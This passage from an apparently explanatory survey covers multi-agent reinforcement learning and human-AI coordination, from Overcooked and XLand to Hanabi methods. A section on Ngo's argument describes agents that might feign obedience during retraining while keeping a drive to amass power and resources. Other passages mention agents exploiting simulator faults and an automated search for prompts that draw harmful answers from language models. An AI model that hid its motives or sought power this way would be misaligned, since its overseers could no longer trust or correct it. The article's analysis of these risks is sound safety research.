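This suggests a different explanation for the main result, which Carroll and colleagues also considered. The cloned model plays more erratically than a trained agent, so an agent that practises with it sees more of the kitchen's possible situations. Perhaps this variety helped the agent, and the model's likeness to people didn't matter. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely. One of their two reasons was that the population-based agents should also have seen more variety, yet they failed too. This is weak evidence, because the population had only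 three agents.

The better explanation is that the agents had the wrong expectations about their partners. In two of the kitchens, the researchers also tested a planning program that did no learning. It worked out a nearly optimal joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, looked at what its partner had done, and planned again. Because it could make a new plan from any position, no situation was unfamiliar to it. It still did far worse with the proxy than with a copy of itself, apparently in large part because it planned for a partner who wastes no steps. When the researchers gave it the exact proxy to plan with, its score recovered, so a wrong expectation about the partner can greatly reduce performance by itself. But an approximate model was not enough in this case. When the planner used the cloned model instead, it often got stuck in loops.

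Unfamiliar situations also matter, at least between agents. Gessler and colleagues had self-play agents start from a wider range of positions, and the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. They did not repeat this with people, so it is still unclear how much of the failure with people has the same cause.

### Why the team games looked better

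The good reports from Capture the Flag and Dota don't necessarily contradict these results, because the studies made different comparisons. In Capture the Flag, mixed pairs did better than pairs of people. Carroll and colleagues asked whether an agent did as well with a human partner as an agent trained with a human model would have. An agent can be a more useful teammate than a person and still do worse than an agent trained that way. Neither team-game project made this second comparison, so we don't know how well their agents would have done if they had been trained with a human model.

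The games also differ in how closely teammates have to coordinate. In a narrow kitchen, one cook in the wrong place stops both, while two Capture the Flag players can ignore each other and still each fetch flags. No study has varied this within a team game and tested the result with people, but Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, compared two Overcooked kitchens that differ in this way. They paired students with four kinds of agent, all trained on a shared reward with pools of simulated partners, and counted useful handovers, such as an onion that one player puts on the counter and the other cooks.

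Teams with more handovers scored higher in Forced Coordination, where the cooks depend on each other (a correlation of 0.81), but the correlation was only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where a cook can manage alone. Agents in Counter Circuit left between 70 and 98 percent of the humans' handovers untouched, compared with about 40 percent in Forced Coordination. Some of these may not have been offers, since a person in Counter Circuit can put an onion down for other reasons. A good score shows good coordination only when the task requires it, and Capture the Flag requires less than a kitchen like Forced Coordination.

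If coordination is optional, individual skill can make up for a lack of it, and the Counter Circuit result shows that players can score well this way without coordinating. It is reasonable to guess that this also happened in the team games, but confirming it would require a comparison at equal skill.

Competition between teams does not by itself ensure that agents will cooperate well with a human teammate. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* treats Dota 2 as equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game because teammates share all their information. This makes sense when a team is five copies of one policy, which can act like a single player, but not when a person replaces one of the copies.

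The last difference is the variety in training. Jaderberg and colleagues kept changing their agents' teammates and maps, whereas each of Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents trained with one partner in one kitchen. Strouse and colleagues got better results with a population of 32, which suggests that variety among partners helps, and an agent they trained with a frozen pool of partners did better still. But variety among partners can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI Five trained only with copies of itself as teammates and people still enjoyed playing with it. Its opponents may have had some of the same effect by constantly disrupting its plans and forcing it into unfamiliar situations, although nobody has tested this. Carroll and colleagues thought that varying the kitchens might also help self-play, because an agent that had to cope with any layout might be forced to learn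 more general ways of coordinating, closer to those people use.

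## Open-ended worlds of competing agents and the safety objection to them (2019 to 2021)

Carroll and colleagues' suggestion about varying the kitchens is an example of a broader idea, that an agent that has to cope with many worlds and many other agents may learn skills it can use anywhere. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built training worlds based on this idea. They mainly wanted more capable agents, not better partners for people, and much of the training was competitive. During this period, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that such training could give agents dangerous motives, and that briefly retraining them to work for people might only teach them to hide those motives.

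### Where new challenges come from

An agent has nothing more to learn from a game with a fixed solution once it has found that solution. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitary version of Go, in which one player puts black stones on an empty board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board. Adding a second player who takes alternate turns placing white stones turns this into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

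Researchers can keep a lone agent learning by building new environments for it, but this takes about as much work as designing video games. Other learning agents provide new challenges without that work. When one agent improves, the others' old policies work less well, and once they adapt, the first agent has a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call such a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

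An autocurriculum may cycle through the same strategies without producing better agents. In rock-paper-scissors, if a population mostly plays rock, its rivals learn to play paper, which makes scissors the better choice, and then rock again. Trainers reduce this risk by also using older versions of the agent as opponents, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five.

Cooperation can generate challenges too. If several villages fish the same lake, each gains by catching more, until the fish run out. The villages can agree to punish overfishing, but then each would rather leave the punishing to the others. Leibo and colleagues expect that solving one problem of this kind usually creates another, so a group could keep learning for a long time. The best-known experiment of that year, however, got its challenges from a contest between two teams.

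### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At every step, each hider earned 1 point if no hider was in a seeker's view and lost 1 point otherwise, while each seeker received the opposite. The seekers could not move during the first 40 percent of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

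The agents trained by self-play. They got no reward for touching the objects but learned to use them in a series of strategies and counter-strategies.

| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use a ramp to get over the wall | About 100 million |
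| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Riding a box was possible only because the simulation let agents push themselves along while standing on something they were holding. The agents also found and exploited outright faults in the simulated physics.

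Hiders showed some teamwork, often fetching one box each. During the preparation time, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Baker and colleagues interpreted this as division of labour, but extra hiders would raise the number even if they ignored each other. In the reported experiments every teammate was also a copy of the same network, so the agents, like OpenAI Five, had practised cooperating only with copies of themselves.

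The researchers also retrained the agents on five new tasks, such as counting hidden boxes or putting boxes on marked spots. On three of the tasks, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher than two comparison groups. Each task involved only one agent, so the tests measured whether skills with objects carried over, but not whether teamwork did.

### XLand: generated worlds, goals and rivals

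Hide-and-seek has only one goal for each side. DeepMind's XLand, which Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) describe in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, also varied the goals. A program generated three-dimensional worlds with ramps and loose objects, then gave each player a goal made of simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere" or "be near a yellow pyramid", sometimes combined using "and", "or" and "not". Each episode lasted 900 steps (two minutes), and a player earned 1 point for every step its goal was met. Each player knew only its own goal.

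Depending on the goals, the same world could hold a contest, a common-payoff game or something in between. Stooke and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

cooperativeness = (combinations in which every player scores) / (combinations in which at least one player scores)

Suppose one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid. The players can meet both goals, only the first, only the second, or neither. At least one player scores in three of these four cases and both score in one, so cooperativeness is 1/3. It is 1 when both players have the same goal, and 0 in hide-and-seek.

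The ratio measures whether the players' goals are compatible, not whether they need each other to achieve them. If both want a pyramid next to a sphere, one can do all the carrying while the other stands still. A good score in a game with a cooperativeness of 1 is therefore weak evidence of coordination, as is a good score in a roomy Overcooked kitchen, where the players don't need each other either.

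Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the system filtered them. It tried each proposed task ten times with the agent and ten times with a program that pressed buttons at random. It kept the task only if the agent reliably beat the random program but did not already score highly, and the random program did badly. Several agents trained in parallel, each with its own filter thresholds, which population-based training adjusted.

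The process ran for five generations. At first, the only other players were one that stood still and one that acted at random. The best agent of each generation then joined them, and the next generation began by learning to imitate it. In the first two generations, agents earned rewards for meeting a goal and then undoing it, which made them explore. Later generations trained on the ordinary score.

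The final agent scored at least some points in every test task that Stooke and colleagues judged a person could solve, including games it had never trained on. The test games were spread evenly from fully competitive to fully cooperative, and the agent's advantage over the older agents used for comparison was greatest in the competitive ones.

From the third generation on, the filter also chose more competitive games and stronger opponents, although nobody had programmed it to. This is probably because a capable opponent keeps a game difficult, while an agent soon masters a game without an opponent. If so, choosing tasks by difficulty can unintentionally reduce an agent's practice at cooperation.

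### How the XLand agents treated other players

Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the final-generation agent from different points in training and paired them in every combination. In one game, each player had to carry either of two spheres to its own floor, and the other player wanted only one of those two. Later versions more often took the sphere the other player did not want, even though this did not necessarily raise their score.

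Another game was a version of Chicken, in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. The agent cooperated more with a copy of itself as training went on, but dominated more when paired with early versions. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation is harder with a less capable partner. A person new to a game is also a less capable partner, so results with copies could make the agent look more cooperative than it would be with a beginner.

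One habit looked less promising. If another player was holding an object relevant to the agent's goal, the agent would tag that player, removing them from the world for three seconds, whatever they intended. This is sensible among rivals, but the agent would also tag a human teammate who was bringing the object over to help.

The agent was also poor at achieving goals through another player. In a task called Make Follow, the other player was programmed to follow the agent, and the agent scored whenever that player touched a red floor. The agent only had to lead the player there, but it never scored, because it did not experiment to find out how the player would respond. After 30 minutes of extra training on this task, it succeeded consistently.

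The agents never scored on a few percent of the tasks in the main test set. Nearly all of these required the other player to hold something or stand on a particular floor. Stooke and colleagues classed them as impossible and excluded them when reporting that the agent scored in every solvable task. They were impossible because the other player would not cooperate, and many could be done with a willing person instead. The reported result therefore excludes the tasks that depended most on a partner's help.

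A person can control a player in XLand, but the co-players in these tests were all programs.

### Melting Pot: trained populations meet strangers

XLand's cooperation tests used versions of one agent, whereas DeepMind's Melting Pot tested agents with unfamiliar bots. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built 21 games, most for about eight players, ranging from pure contests to games in which all players receive the same payoff. For each game, they trained a group of agents by population play. Then, in about 85 test scenarios, they replaced some of the agents with bots the group had not encountered in training.

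The bots were trained separately, with rewards chosen to produce particular habits. One bot, for example, helped clean a river only if others were cleaning it. The tested agents were in the majority in some scenarios and newcomers among bots with settled conventions in others. The second case is closer to the position of an agent joining a group of people.

The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, each in two versions, one where every agent kept its own reward and one where all the agents shared their rewards equally. The agents with shared rewards did worse on average with unfamiliar players than those that kept their own. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating pays well only if the other player cooperates too, two of the three kinds of shared-reward agent scored as well in training as those that kept their own rewards, but with unfamiliar bots their scores fell closer to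 those of random play. They had met only cooperators in training, so they had not learned to protect themselves from players who exploited them.

The result was the opposite in Clean Up, where players earn points by picking berries but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Only agents trained with shared rewards learned to play it much better than chance. Leibo and colleagues concluded that a good agent must be able to switch between selfish and cooperative behaviour as the situation requires. Their suite also had two cooking games modelled on Overcooked, but no agents learned to play these better than chance, even with their training partners, so the results cannot be compared with those from the kitchens.

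All these scores count only what the tested agents earned. For a person sharing a world with such agents, what everyone else earns matters more. Leibo and colleagues measured this in scenarios where the bots outnumbered the tested agents, leaving out the zero-sum games. The bots earned more on average alongside agents trained with shared rewards. This shows that the usual score can rank agents in nearly the reverse of the order their partners would choose. Some of the bots' gain probably came from exploiting the agents trained this way, though, so it does not show good coordination.

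### Ngo's argument

Ngo worried about why an agent behaves well, which neither kind of score would reveal. *Multi-agent safety* (Ngo, 2020) starts from the question of how developers might train artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad cognitive abilities like those of people. They would need a long series of suitable challenges, which might be too difficult to design by hand. Autocurricula offer a way round this. Human evolution is a reason to take them seriously, because competing and cooperating with other people helped to make humans intelligent.

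Ngo expects that the most important skills an agent learns in such a world will be ones that nobody directly rewards. For example, agents that earn points for gathering virtual food might work out how objects move, invent ways to communicate or form alliances to get more of it. The shelters in hide-and-seek are a small example, since the reward depended only on who could see whom.

This weakens the usual way of making an agent safe, which is to reward good behaviour and penalise bad. The food is only there to make the agents learn, so it's not clear what good behaviour would mean in such a world. The training also strengthens whatever helps in almost every situation, and Ngo's main examples are gathering resources and building coalitions. An agent that first collects resources for some other purpose may end up pursuing them for their own sake.

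The developers then retrain the agent for real work. Ngo expects this to take little time, just as people need only a few years to learn a modern job after a very long evolution. His example is an agent that wants to amass resources and is retrained as a company's chief executive, who should not hoard them for itself. The agent could lose its old motive, or it could keep it and conclude that the best way to satisfy it in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. In either case, it would look like a good chief executive during the retraining.

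Ngo considers the second outcome more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas the first requires removing a motive that training has reinforced for a very long time. Nick Bostrom's better-known argument is that agents that already have goals, almost regardless of what those goals are, have reason to seek resources. Ngo distinguishes his own argument from Bostrom's because it concerns how training produces goals.

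XLand supports the premise about short retraining, at least for skills. Thirty minutes of extra practice raised the agent's average score on hand-made tasks from 39 to 77 percent of an upper limit, while agents trained from scratch reached 9 percent in the same time. But the crucial claim is about motives, and the comparison between one inference and one removal rests on intuition about how learning works rather than measurement. That claim also assumes the agent can plan far ahead and understands that it is being retrained.

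Another XLand test does not settle whether Ngo is right. When Stooke and colleagues changed the agent's goal in the middle of a game, it did almost as well as if it had started afresh with the new goal. But these agents had received many different goals in training, so no single goal was reinforced throughout. Training instead reinforced whatever helped with many goals, such as tagging a player who held a useful object. Ngo's argument is about motives that are useful in this general way.

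Ngo's 2021 post *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* argues more broadly that competition with other people may have made humans deceptive, manipulative and hungry for power, and that competition could produce the same traits in AI. The post calls multi-agent training one of the most likely ways to build AGI and one of the most dangerous, although Ngo adds that he does not believe all eight claims as stated.

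### Rewarding obedience during training

Ngo proposes shaping the agents' motives during the long first phase, before those motives become fixed. People, or characters standing in for them, would give the agents instructions inside the virtual world, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions would often conflict with what the agents already wanted, because if obeying always brought more food as well, training could not distinguish agents that wanted to obey from agents that only wanted food. For the same reason, Ngo would include some orders that people would never want carried out in reality.

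Orders that oppose an agent's existing motives could help by weakening those motives. Suppose an agent that wants food is told to throw its food away. If it expects more food later in return, it may obey for the sake of the food. If it expects nothing in return, it will refuse, and the penalty will weaken its desire for food. Such orders would not help with an agent that understood how training works, because it could obey every order to keep its motives from being changed.

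*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a similar plan. The plan would train agents in a world that rewards cooperation, honesty and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Citing Ngo, the paper suggests also rewarding agents for following human instructions. The plan also uses transparency tools, which let people examine what a network has learned. These tools would matter a great deal if Ngo is right, because behaviour alone would not distinguish an obedient agent from one pretending to be obedient.

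In a related post of September 2020, Ngo asked how a training world could favour obedience without humans constantly giving orders. In his example, a strong agent sees little of its surroundings and a weaker one sees more. If they share a goal, the strong agent does better by following the weaker one's instructions. This would be much cheaper than having people give the instructions, but agents might learn to obey other agents and not humans. Ngo suggested varying the training widely and involving people in a small part of it. His introduction to the series, *Shaping safer goals*, describes all its proposals as "speculative brainstorming".

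### Could obedience be only a means?

One commenter on *Multi-agent safety* replied that the argument about the chief executive also applies to the remedy. Agents that already want resources and survival when they receive their first instruction may learn that obeying people is a good way to get both. Ngo agreed that this was a concern but hoped that timing would help, because retraining a chief executive might be like starting a new task 99 percent of the way through training, while instructions could begin 20 percent of the way through. He added that opposing an agent's existing motives is much easier in a virtual world than in a real job.

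His later scheme is more vulnerable to this objection because the strong agent's obedience is a means to its own goal from the start. It follows the weak agent because the weak agent's information helps it reach that goal, and it loses this reason to obey once it can get the information itself.

Another commenter described agents that obey because they know disobedience means death, and that stop obeying once they leave the simulation and no longer fear it. The commenter also raised the problem of judging obedience automatically. If the order is to jump and the program rewards time off the ground, agents will learn to leap off cliffs or climb trees. They might also learn to imitate the voice that gives the orders and shout "bring food" at the others. The others would then learn to distrust any instruction not in exactly the usual form, which would prepare them poorly for working with people.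 Ngo said he meant obedience to the spirit of an instruction, but a program that rewards only literal compliance could not teach this.

### Does group life also select for honesty?

Another reply came from a commenter on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, who observed that if humans became deceptive by evolving among other people, they became honest the same way. Perhaps agents trained in groups would be no more deceptive than a single agent trained to please human judges.

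The discussion that followed was about when honesty is an advantage. Another commenter argued that honesty evolved because groups benefited when members could make believable promises or put liars at a disadvantage. Without such pressure, the commenter thought, deception would probably work better. They also cited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's calculation about a gene that makes its carrier rescue drowning children despite a one in ten risk of dying. If the child is the rescuer's own, it has an even chance of carrying the gene, so the rescues save five copies of the gene for each one lost. With more distant relatives, the advantage soon disappears.

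Copies of one network are, in this sense, more closely related than members of any family. Self-play should therefore favour helping one's copies, but this gives an agent no reason to be honest with humans. The same exchange raised the possibility that AI systems could evolve to be honest only with each other.

Leibo and colleagues' essay on autocurricula offers some support for the more hopeful view. It describes a theory of human self-domestication, in which early societies punished aggressive members, often with death, until people became more tolerant of strangers. Language made it easier to agree on whom to punish, and tolerance in turn may have helped language to develop. If the theory is right, a group can select against some of the traits Ngo fears. But its members must be able to recognise offenders and act together against them, so a simulated world would need to let agents do both.

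The two sides disagree about how agents would behave in situations unlike their training, and researchers could test this. They could let agents compete for resources for a long time, retrain them briefly to help people, and then remove the penalty for refusing to help. If Ngo is right, many of the agents would go back to gathering resources. If agents easily learn obedience as a means to other goals, those rewarded for it from early in training would also go back to gathering resources. If living in groups can produce honesty, agents from groups that punished liars should stay honest with new partners even when lying would benefit them.

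The experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind did not test these predictions. Melting Pot came closest by showing that rewards in training affect how agents treat strangers, but its agents were not retrained afterward, and nothing suggests that they were hiding anything. The XLand agents' tendency to dominate weaker players fits equally well with the fear that agents cooperate only until they gain an advantage and with Stooke and colleagues' simpler explanation that a weak partner is hard to cooperate with.

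### What became of this approach by 2026

Some of this research focused on designing training worlds automatically. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) developed methods that keep generating levels at the edge of what the learner can do, and tested them on mazes, racing tracks and rough ground for a walking robot. Most of these tasks have no other player to cooperate with.

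*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reintroduced the other player, but as an opponent. Its method, MAESTRO, chooses the world and the opponent together, because the hardest world and the hardest opponent, each chosen separately, may not make the most instructive combination. It was designed for two-player zero-sum games, and Samvelyan tested it in laser tag and car racing against other trained agents. The thesis ends with an evolutionary search for prompts that make language models produce harmful answers.

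Melting Pot led to a public contest, and *Beyond the high score* (2025) analysed the entries to find which cooperative abilities contributed to their results. A successor, the Concordia Contest, replaced the small game worlds with situations described in language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that the contest tested how well language-model agents cooperate in new settings with unfamiliar partners whose interests only partly match theirs. The agents showed promise but had clear limits, and the paper called for models with stronger zero-shot coordination.

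In 2020, Ngo remarked that GPT-3, an early large language model, came closest to his picture of long general training followed by brief specialisation. GPT-3 learned from text, not from competition. The leading systems of 2026 are also trained first on text, although some researchers now train language models further by having them play against themselves.

Almost none of this work included human partners. The agents in hide-and-seek, XLand, Melting Pot and MAESTRO played with other programs. Cross-Environment Cooperation, a later method that trains agents across many generated kitchens, was tested with people, but its agents had learned from a shared reward and had never faced an opponent.

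## Training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions (2020 onward)

Carroll and colleagues addressed clashing conventions by training agents with a model of human play, which requires recordings of people playing. From 2020, other researchers looked for learning rules that would lead separate training runs to compatible policies without human data. They worked with common-payoff games, mainly Hanabi, so their agents had never faced an opponent.

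### Other-Play and the ten levers

Hu and colleagues started from the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the game's situations, observations and actions so that every action has the same consequences and reward under its new name. Each of the 120 ways to rearrange Hanabi's five colours is a symmetry, including swapping all the red and blue cards, but swapping the 1s and 2s is not, because every stack starts with a 1.

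Self-play looks for the policy that does best with an exact copy of itself. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, looks for the policy that does best with a relabelled copy:

Other-Play objective = average of J(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries φ

J is the expected return of a pair, π is the policy, and φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling. In practice, each player gets its own random relabelling at the start of every training game, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A convention such as "a red hint means discard your first card" then usually fails, so training does not favor it.

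In Hu and colleagues' main example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they receive its payoff, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing. An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the 1.0 levers, since that earns the most when its partner is a copy of itself. Agents from two separate runs choose the same lever with probability 1/9, so they average 0.11 when paired in cross-play.

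A relabelling can shuffle the nine equal levers in any way, but it has to leave the tenth alone, because no other lever pays 0.9. If p is the probability that the policy chooses the tenth lever, then:

Other-Play return = 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

The first term covers both players choosing the tenth lever, and the second covers both choosing among the other nine and matching one time in nine. The return is 0.11 at p = 0 and 0.9 at p = 1, so the best policy is to choose the tenth lever, which self-play avoids. In the experiment, separately trained Other-Play agents chose that lever. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) gets the same answer by restricting agents to policies that treat equivalent levers alike.

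Other-Play needs an option that differs from the others, like the odd lever. In the path game, every policy earns 0.5 under Other-Play, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to take either side.

Even when a better option exists, Other-Play may leave more than one way to reach it. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game in which two players choose between two levers twice and see each other's first choice before making the second. If their first choices match, they can both repeat them or both switch. Either plan works perfectly when both players follow it, and Other-Play rates the two equally, but if one player repeats and the other switches, their second choices will never match.

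### Other-Play in Hanabi

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a self-play method, which raised its agents' average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. They also tried an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable or safe to discard. This task alone raised the average more, to 17.65, apparently because it encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal. With both changes, the average was 22.07. Self-play scores stayed at about 24 throughout.

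Some private conventions survived Other-Play training. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not disrupt this rule because it is the same for every colour.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, both trained with the extra task. The researchers alternated which agent came first and had both agents play the same decks with different people. Pairs with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 percent of games. Pairs with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85 percent. In 20 same-deck comparisons, the Other-Play agent did better 15 times and worse 3 times (p = 0.004).

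This is good evidence that Other-Play helped with these players, although the sample was small. The self-play agent's result also suggests that cross-play scores can overstate how well an agent will play with people. That agent had averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs that differed only in their random seed, more than twice its score with people.

### Reading past moves literally

Other-Play removes only the conventions that treat equivalent things differently. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the wider question of how much an agent should infer from its partner's moves beyond their literal content.

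Off-Belief Learning begins with a fixed reference policy, π₀, which usually chooses moves at random. The agent learns a new policy, π₁, while assuming that everybody has followed π₀ until now and that everybody will follow π₁ from now on. It values a position as follows:

value = average return if everyone plays π₁ from here, over the hidden states that are likely if everyone played π₀ until now

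A random player does not choose hints to fit the cards, so its hints carry only their literal content. An agent still has reason to give hints if it assumes that its partner will make good use of that content in later play. An agent trained simply as the best response to a random partner does not make this assumption, so it has little reason to tell its partner anything.

The effect appears in a small game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob does not. Bob can guess, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or decline for 0.5. Alice can switch a light on or off, give up 5 points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents use the light, but half of the runs learn that "on" means cat and half that it means dog, so pairs from different runs score either 10 or −10. If Bob instead assumes that Alice acted at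 random, the light gives him no information and a guess is worth 0 on average, so he declines. For Alice, using the light is then worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and showing the pet is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She therefore shows the pet, and every pair of separately trained agents scores 5.

Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ always leads to the same π₁. Their rule chooses better moves with higher probability instead of always taking the best one, so ties between moves don't make π₁ ambiguous. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. On the last turn, π₀ determines what the player believes, and those beliefs determine how good each move is. This fixes the policy for the last turn, which then fixes the policy for the turn before it, and so on. In self-play, by contrast, what a hint means depends on the policy that the agents are still learning, so more than one meaning can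 be self-reinforcing.

Players who consider only literal content miss a lot of information. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the process, using the finished policy as the reference for the next level. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner has been playing like a level 1 agent, which shares useful facts and makes sensible moves. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the level 2 agent infers that the partner knows of a problem with it.

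These are average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column shows play with a bot that learned to copy games from an online platform.

| Method | Same run | Separate runs | Bot copying people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

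Level 1 of Off-Belief Learning shows how far two players can get in Hanabi with almost no conventions. It scores lower than Other-Play in cross-play but five points higher when paired with the bot that imitates people. Hu and colleagues regard their results as support for the idea that better cross-play brings better coordination with humans. That idea holds from one Off-Belief level to the next, but not when level 1 is compared with Other-Play.

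Conventions return at the higher levels. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) measures how far agents rely on more than the literal content of hints, and reports a rise from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5. *The Convention Gap* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees this rise. Unlike in self-play, each level builds on the one below, so separate runs mostly build the same conventions.

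During training, an Off-Belief Learning agent repeatedly imagines a hand it might be holding, then plays the next few moves from that position to see what they earn. This requires a simulator that can start from any position and a second network that guesses the hidden cards. The uniqueness proof also assumes that players take turns. If both walkers on the path move at once, Off-Belief Learning is identical to self-play.

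### When people score the same but prefer one partner

The club test of Other-Play recorded only scores. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) also recorded participants' opinions. It compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows handwritten rules, including common human conventions. Each of 29 adults played three games with each agent without knowing which was which, and the researchers balanced the order across participants.

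Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but in the final comparison participants favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which partner they preferred, trusted and understood. The exception was a question about mental effort. The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced were much more critical of Other-Play than the novices, who rated the two partners similarly.

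The sample is too small to show that the two partners were equally effective, but some people clearly preferred the partner they scored worse with. All three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them totalled 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

Part of the explanation is that a Hanabi score is shared by the pair and also depends on the deck. People can raise it by working around a partner's odd habits but still dislike having to. Experienced players also expect hints to have their usual meanings. One participant complained of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner.

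A bot's visible mistakes may matter more to human teammates than their effect on the score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight bots with 241 people, who could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. In 43 percent of the cases where they pressed it after the bot played a card, the bot had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. The team's score predicted the bot's teamwork rating only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20 excluding a bot that played at random.

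The larger study's results also differ from those of 2021. Off-Belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people do not object to partners just because they are learned. Participants rated Other-Play and SmartBot similarly, whereas those in the 2021 study clearly preferred SmartBot. The many experienced players in the 2021 study may explain the difference.

### More randomness in self-play

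Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and Off-Belief Learning needs its special simulator. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) found in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that ordinary self-play can sometimes do without either. They increased the entropy bonus, which many learning algorithms already include to reward a policy for keeping its choices varied. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, and a number α sets the size of the bonus.

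The path example shows why this helps. If each walker keeps left with probability p, the total that learning increases is:

p² + (1 − p)² + 2α × H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of one walker's choice, measured with natural logarithms. When α is below 0.5, the total has two peaks, one on each side of p = 0.5, and which one a run reaches depends on chance. When α is above 0.5, the only peak is at p = 0.5, so every run ends there. Forkel and colleagues proved a general version for common-payoff games, showing that with a large enough α, training from any starting point leads to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries. The proof applies to an idealised learner that stores a probability for every situation and follows the exact slope. In an earlier version of the paper, they extended it to learning in noisy steps, but they found a mistake and withdrew that part.

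A policy this random plays badly, so after training the agent always takes the action its policy makes most likely. On the path, this leaves a tie and gains nothing, but in Hanabi the method worked extremely well. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted two-player agents' average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, slightly above Off-Belief Learning's, while their self-play average barely moved, from 24.51 to 24.48. In the five-player game, raising α from 0.01 to 0.08 lifted cross-play from 0.32 to 21.27. Some of the poor cross-play that researchers had blamed on self-play itself may therefore have come from setting α too low.

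The method can also make agents agree on a poor policy. With nearly random partners in the ten-lever game, a 1.0 lever earns about 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever about 0.09. High entropy therefore makes the nine equal levers look better, and the agents miss the 0.9 lever, the only one they could agree on. Forkel and colleagues found a similar failure when they raised the penalty for showing Bob the pet. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when α was so high that the agents learned almost nothing. The study included no human players.

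### Partners that must take another route

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) accept that partners will have different conventions and prepare the agent for many of them. During training, they pick a situation in the game and penalise the partner for getting close to it, so the partner has to find another way to do the job, such as a different route through the kitchen. The main agent practises partly with copies of itself and partly with these restricted partners. It earns the ordinary reward and does not know which situation its partner is avoiding. Over time, the system reduces how often it blocks essential situations, such as picking up an ingredient, because a partner that avoids them is of little use. The method is closely related to training with a population of partners, but one network plays all the restricted partners.

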